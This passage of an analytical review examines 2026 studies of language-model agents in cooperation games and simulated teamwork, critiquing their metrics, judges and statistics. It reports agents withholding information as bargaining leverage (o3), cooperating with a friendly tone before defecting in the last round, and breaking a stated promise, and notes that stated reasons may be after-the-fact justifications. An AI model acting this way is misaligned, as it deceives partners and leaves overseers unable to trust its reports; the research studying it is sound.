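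The four models without reasoning rank first through fourth by contributions. Payoffs separate the two groups less clearly, since GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning, earns slightly less than three of the reasoning models. At higher reasoning settings, o3-mini contributes more but earns less. Punishment is a likely cause of the lower payoffs, because each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rises from 0.22 at the low setting to 0.88 at the high one. At the high setting, the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed. However, the high setting and o1-preview each had only one run.

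Many of these comparisons are between different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that earlier and later models also differ in training data, human feedback, scale and safety tuning. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is safer, but the results vary. Step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced GPT-4o's cooperation. Reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated with or without extended thinking, or to Gemini 3 Flash, which defected in both cases. In Affonso's ten-round games, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of the one-shot result. Reasoning may favour defection in one-shot games and reciprocity in repeated ones.

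CoopEval's evidence that models defect even without reasoning comes mainly from Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-30B is not a reasoning model, but the prompt told it to think step by step, and a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's cooperation. Other recent models cooperate without reasoning. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost 100% of the time however much history it saw. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80.

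### Disposition or obedience

CoopEval's prompt tells models to maximise their own points, which in a one-shot dilemma requires defecting. A model that cooperated would be disobeying its instructions or making a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction because a game is a true dilemma only if the players care about nothing but points. The 2025 studies did not tell models to maximise their points or to help the group.

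One comparison suggests that the prompt matters a great deal. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as CoopEval's, multiplied by 100, but GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of trials there and about half the time in CoopEval. The instructions differed, but CoopEval also made GPT-4o think step by step and replaced descriptions such as giving or keeping points with neutral labels.

The size of the payoffs may also matter, although multiplying them all by 100 leaves the incentives unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales and found that the scale alone substantially changed how much they cooperated. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated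 more when given the cooperative persona.

The case for a disposition rests on models that defect without being told to be selfish. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, a goal not given in the prompt. But the prompt included each agent's cumulative payoff and a request for the best strategy, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to earn points. Llama 3.3 also mentioned its own payoff, but as a reason to contribute everything.

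Obedience could equally explain the cooperation in CoopEval. The instruction stays the same when Tewolde and colleagues add a mechanism, and the models still most often cite their own payoff and the strategic equilibrium as reasons for their moves. A score of 0.8 with contracts is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. To separate disposition from obedience, researchers could run the same models in the same games with the instruction, without it, and with an instruction to maximise the group's total.

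## Measures of competence, reasoning and predictive value

Unlike in CoopEval, agents in the study by Yadav and colleagues are told to cooperate and lose nothing by helping, so selfish instructions and conflicting payoffs cannot explain a group's poor performance. Two other studies from 2026 examine what agents say as well as what they do, and whether behaviour in simple games predicts teamwork on scientific tasks.

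### Helping at no cost

Yadav and colleagues put ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The program divides 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece, and agents keep a copy of any piece they send.

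If agent $i$ submits $x_{i,t}$ tasks in round $t$, at $10,000 each, its own revenue and the group's are

$$R_i = 10{,}000 \sum_{t=1}^{20} x_{i,t}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{10} R_i .$$

Sending a piece never changes the sender's $R_i$, but it can raise $W$, which every agent is prompted to maximise. An agent that requests everything it needs in one round can submit its tasks in the next, so a perfect group completes about 200 tasks. A script that plays this way averaged 204 tasks.

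Eight models from 2025 reached between 6% and 79% of that ceiling. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When the program makes all the requests, low output should reveal agents that do not answer them. When the program answers all the requests, low output should reveal agents that do not ask for the right pieces or submit their work. The first three columns give output as a percentage of the ceiling:

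| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes that mention withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1% |
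| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3% |

Group output alone can't show whether agents failed to help or failed to do the work. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, have similar output when nothing is automated, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5-mini does almost perfectly once the program answers its requests, while Flash does well once the program makes the requests. OpenAI's o3 ranks last when requests are automated and second when answers are automated.

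The last column comes from the private notes that agents write every round. Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it to bargain. o3 called one piece "a great bargaining chip". In another note, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders actually keep their copies, but the instructions printed in the paper do not mention this rule. Some of o3's withholding may therefore come from a mistaken belief that it would lose any piece it sent.

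The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to help is much weaker. Its notes hardly ever mention withholding, and it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When requests were automated, it answered 77% of them and submitted 61% of its ready tasks, down from 95%, so part of its low output came from failing to finish its own work. The effect of unanswered requests also compounds when a task needs several pieces. If each of a task's four pieces has a 77% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all four arrive only about a third of the time.

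Even the share of requests answered is an imperfect measure of willingness. It should be 100% when the program answers every request, but the published figures for that condition range from 73% to 114%. Unrequested pieces can raise the figure above 100%, and duplicate requests may lower it.

The paper's data show no clear relationship between capability and cooperation, although its title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. Output correlated at 0.16 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

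Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. They spelled out the steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready), paid a bonus of $1,000 for every piece sent, or hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own past notes. The average number of completed tasks changed as follows:

| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Bonus | Hidden information |
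|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

The paper concludes that explicit steps help models that lack competence and that bonuses help models that are unwilling to share. The results for o3 fit this account, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. However, GPT-5-mini gained more from the steps than from the bonus, even though it was among the least helpful models when requests were automated, which suggests unwillingness to share. The steps include an instruction to send what others request, so they address both problems.

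Another of the paper's results, that efficiency collapses when the group grows from 10 agents to 20, depends on a change of metric. The paper reports that o3-mini drops from 95.4% to 46.8%, but the first figure is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, and the second is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for 20 agents. If completed tasks are divided by each group size's maximum, o3-mini's efficiency falls only from 51.4% to 46.8%.

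### Separate scores for actions, reasons and messages

Xie and colleagues give each agent in M3-BENCH separate scores for its actions, stated reasons and messages. Eleven models and 50 people played the benchmark's 24 games, which range from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf.

A program computes the action score using fixed rules. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the score is the average of six rates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness and payoff efficiency raise the score, while defecting in the last two rounds and switching between moves lower it. Suppose an agent cooperates for nine rounds with a partner that always cooperates, then defects in round ten. Retaliation and forgiveness are undefined because the partner never defects. If the program leaves them out, the other four rates average about 0.82, compared with 1 for an agent that never defects.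 The late defection therefore lowers the action score by about 0.18 and the cooperation rate by 0.1.

The other two scores come from a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge. The agent gives a reason of up to 120 tokens with every move, and the judge rates the reason on features such as prosocial intent, self-interest, planning and deception. The judge also sorts each message into one of 15 types, such as a promise or a threat, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the agent's move. It rates everything five times, and the program takes the median.

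If $S_A$, $S_R$ and $S_M$ are the scores for actions, reasons and messages, and $\bar S$ is their average, an agent's overall score and the spread between its three scores are

$$\bar S = \frac{S_A + S_R + S_M}{3}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(S_A-\bar S)^2 + (S_R-\bar S)^2 + (S_M-\bar S)^2}{3}} .$$

Xie and colleagues treat a small spread as a sign that an agent's conduct, reasoning and communication agree. These are some of the results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages and for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards:

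| Player | Dilemma: actions, reasons, messages | Spread | Poker: actions, reasons, messages | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86, 82, 89 | 2.9 | 72, 70, 68 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93, 91, 90 | 1.2 | 85, 83, 78 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96, 93, 88 | 3.3 | 90, 87, 76 | 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 84, 81, 77 | 2.9 | 68, 76, 53 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 pro | 94, 96, 79 | 7.4 | 88, 92, 60 | 13.8 |
| Gemini-3 Deep Think | 89, 93, 76 | 7.3 | 80, 90, 58 | 13.5 |
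| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92, 97, 72 | 10.8 | 85, 94, 50 | 19.0 |

The last three models reason at length before they act, but their messages score far lower than their reasoning. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". The gap is largest in poker, but poker is zero-sum, so players have no shared interest in communicating clearly.

A wide spread is also not evidence of bad intentions. The scoring rules for reasons reward qualities such as a long planning horizon and a good model of the opponent, which a careful plan to betray someone could also have. An agent that had such a plan, wrote smooth messages and mostly cooperated could score highly for its reasons, messages and moves, and so have a small spread.

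The average spread of a model's scores can miss a change that the scores for each round reveal, as the benchmark's best example of hidden opportunism shows. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The judge's score for its prosocial motive was 88 in rounds one to three, 71 in rounds four to nine and 28 in round ten, while its score for self-interest rose from 34 to 63 to 94. Its tone stayed friendly for nine rounds, but its commitments grew vaguer. Yet across all its games of this kind, Kimi has the same average spread as the human players, and the paper rates its consistency as high.

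Kimi's self-interest, including its defection in round ten, also follows from the prompt. The prompt instructed every agent to maximise its own total payoff, gave the number of rounds and required an explanation of how each move served that goal.

A broken promise is better evidence because anyone can check it from the messages and moves, without relying on the agent's account of its reasons. In another of the paper's examples, an unnamed agent wrote in round nine that it would keep cooperating to the end, then defected in round ten.

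### The reliability of judges and stated reasons

Xie and colleagues report that the judge agreed strongly with three experts on 200 episodes and that using a different judge led to the same main findings, but they publish no agreement figures for either check. Their only agreement figure, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (where 1 is perfect agreement), measures how well two human annotators agreed on message types. Taking the median of five ratings reduces random variation but not bias. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is also one of the models tested, and its messages have the highest average score at all four levels of difficulty. Xie and colleagues found no significant sign that the judge favours models from its own developer, but give no numbers.

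Some of the published scores are hard to trust for other reasons. The action score in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the average of four rates. Two of these, cooperation and mutual cooperation, are zero for a player who always defects, so such a player can score at most 50, but its score in the table is 61. A random player scores exactly 50 in all six group games, although the measures differ from game to game.

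The claim that people are more consistent than models has exceptions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, four models had a smaller spread than people. Across the six hardest games, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average spread of 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for people.

A more basic problem is that a model's stated reasons may not describe what caused its choice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to measure the reasoning that agents express. Their prompt asks for a message, then a move, then the reason, so the model writes its reason after its move. Yadav and colleagues describe their agents' private notes as reasoning that precedes action, but their sample output also lists the actions first. In both studies, the explanations could be justifications after the fact, though the private notes could still affect later rounds because agents see them again. CoopEval's analysis of stated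 reasons also has to rely on models' own accounts.

o3's notes are more convincing than most because they agree with independent evidence. It wrote about bargaining, its groups did badly when the program made the requests, and a small payment for sending nearly tripled their output.

### Do game scores predict teamwork?

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether behaviour in games carries over to work. They had 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six games, usually in two groups of five:

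- **Weakest link:** Players choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own.
- **Common pool:** Players take up to 10 tokens each from a pool of 100. What remains triples, and all share it equally.
- **Common pool with sanctions:** Players can then pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** Players must contribute 100 tokens in total over ten rounds, or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.
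- **O-Ring:** Players pay to withdraw resources from a shared pool for their work. A team's output depends on the product of its members' inputs, so one weak member can ruin it.
- **Public goods:** Players keep their tokens, put them in a group pool that doubles, or put them in a pool for everyone that grows by half.

The same models then worked in teams on four scientific tasks, such as finding anomalies in sensor data. Four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report, on one shared budget. GPT-5.4-mini rated the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers ran 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, almost always five times each.

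They estimated how the game scores relate to each rating with a regression of the form

$$y = \alpha + \sum_{g=1}^{6} \beta_g\,\theta_g + \text{controls} + \text{error},$$

where $y$ is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\theta_g$ is the model's behaviour in game $g$, in standard deviations from the average. The controls include the model's size, whether it uses extended reasoning, and its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. They also include the task, the budget and how much of the budget agents could see, the team size and the style of prompt. Each coefficient $\beta_g$ gives the change in the rating for one standard deviation more of the behaviour:

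| Behaviour | Best for the group | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | 10 | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: amount taken | 0 | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions: amount taken | 0 | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: contribution per round | 1 | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: amount withdrawn | 6 | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
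| Public goods: given to group pool | 10 | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for every figure except +0.043, but the results do not show that more cooperative models consistently make better teams. Models that gave more to the group pool in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports scored lower on the other two ratings.

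Only O-Ring withdrawal has the same sign on all three ratings, and more withdrawal does not simply mean less cooperation. If all ten players withdraw $w$ units each, a team's output is

$$P(w) = 1000\left(1 - \frac{10w}{200}\right)\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^5 .$$

Both teams need an output of at least 50 for each player to earn a reward of 20. At $w = 5$, output is 23, so the project fails and each player loses the 5 units they withdrew. At $w = 6$, output is 54 and each player gains 14. At $w = 10$, the project still succeeds, but each player gains only 10. A player who withdraws less than 6 therefore contributes too little, and one who withdraws more wastes resources. The negative coefficients could mean that teams do better when their models are frugal, or when their models invest less in joint work. Kumar and colleagues suggest both readings in different places.

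The two common-pool measures are also hard to interpret separately. On its own, one game's coefficient of +0.651 would mean that taking one standard deviation more raises quality by almost two thirds of the whole scale. The other game, which has sanctions, has a coefficient of −0.520. Models probably behave similarly in the two games, so the effects largely cancel. For a model one standard deviation above average in both, the net difference in quality is +0.131.

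As in GovSim, some game scores may reflect a tendency to choose large numbers. Several small models made nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed about nine times what was needed to the collective-risk fund. These choices would make them look highly cooperative in the first game and greedy in the second.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats the 3,473 combinations as if they were largely independent. A model's game scores are the same in all its science runs, so the regression compares only 41 models, using 11 characteristics of each. It also has no separate term for other differences between models that affect performance on these tasks. Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association, and they report no test on models that were not used to fit the regression.

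To check whether the science results had influenced the estimates of game behaviour, they re-estimated that behaviour from the games alone. The O-Ring coefficients barely changed, at −0.022, −0.129 and −0.214. The common-pool coefficients for quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, and the link between weakest-link effort and completeness was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Unlike Xie and colleagues, they publish figures on their judge's reliability. On 50 reports, the judge's ratings differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated with a second model's at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. The accuracy results are therefore the least certain, and they also have the smallest coefficients.

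Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a quick screening test, and report that they are typically 67 times faster than the science tasks. Other timings in the paper suggest a smaller difference. One round of all six games takes 1.5 minutes and one science run takes 10.4 minutes, about seven times as long. A reliable profile needs about 20 repetitions, which take as long as three science runs, although the same profile can be reused for many tasks.

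One experiment in the study tests more directly whether better play in games leads to better teamwork. Prompts that told agents to consider what others believe and intend moved their play toward the group's best outcome by 3.5% of the distance between that outcome and the self-interested one. In the science tasks, similar prompts raised completeness by 0.023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality.
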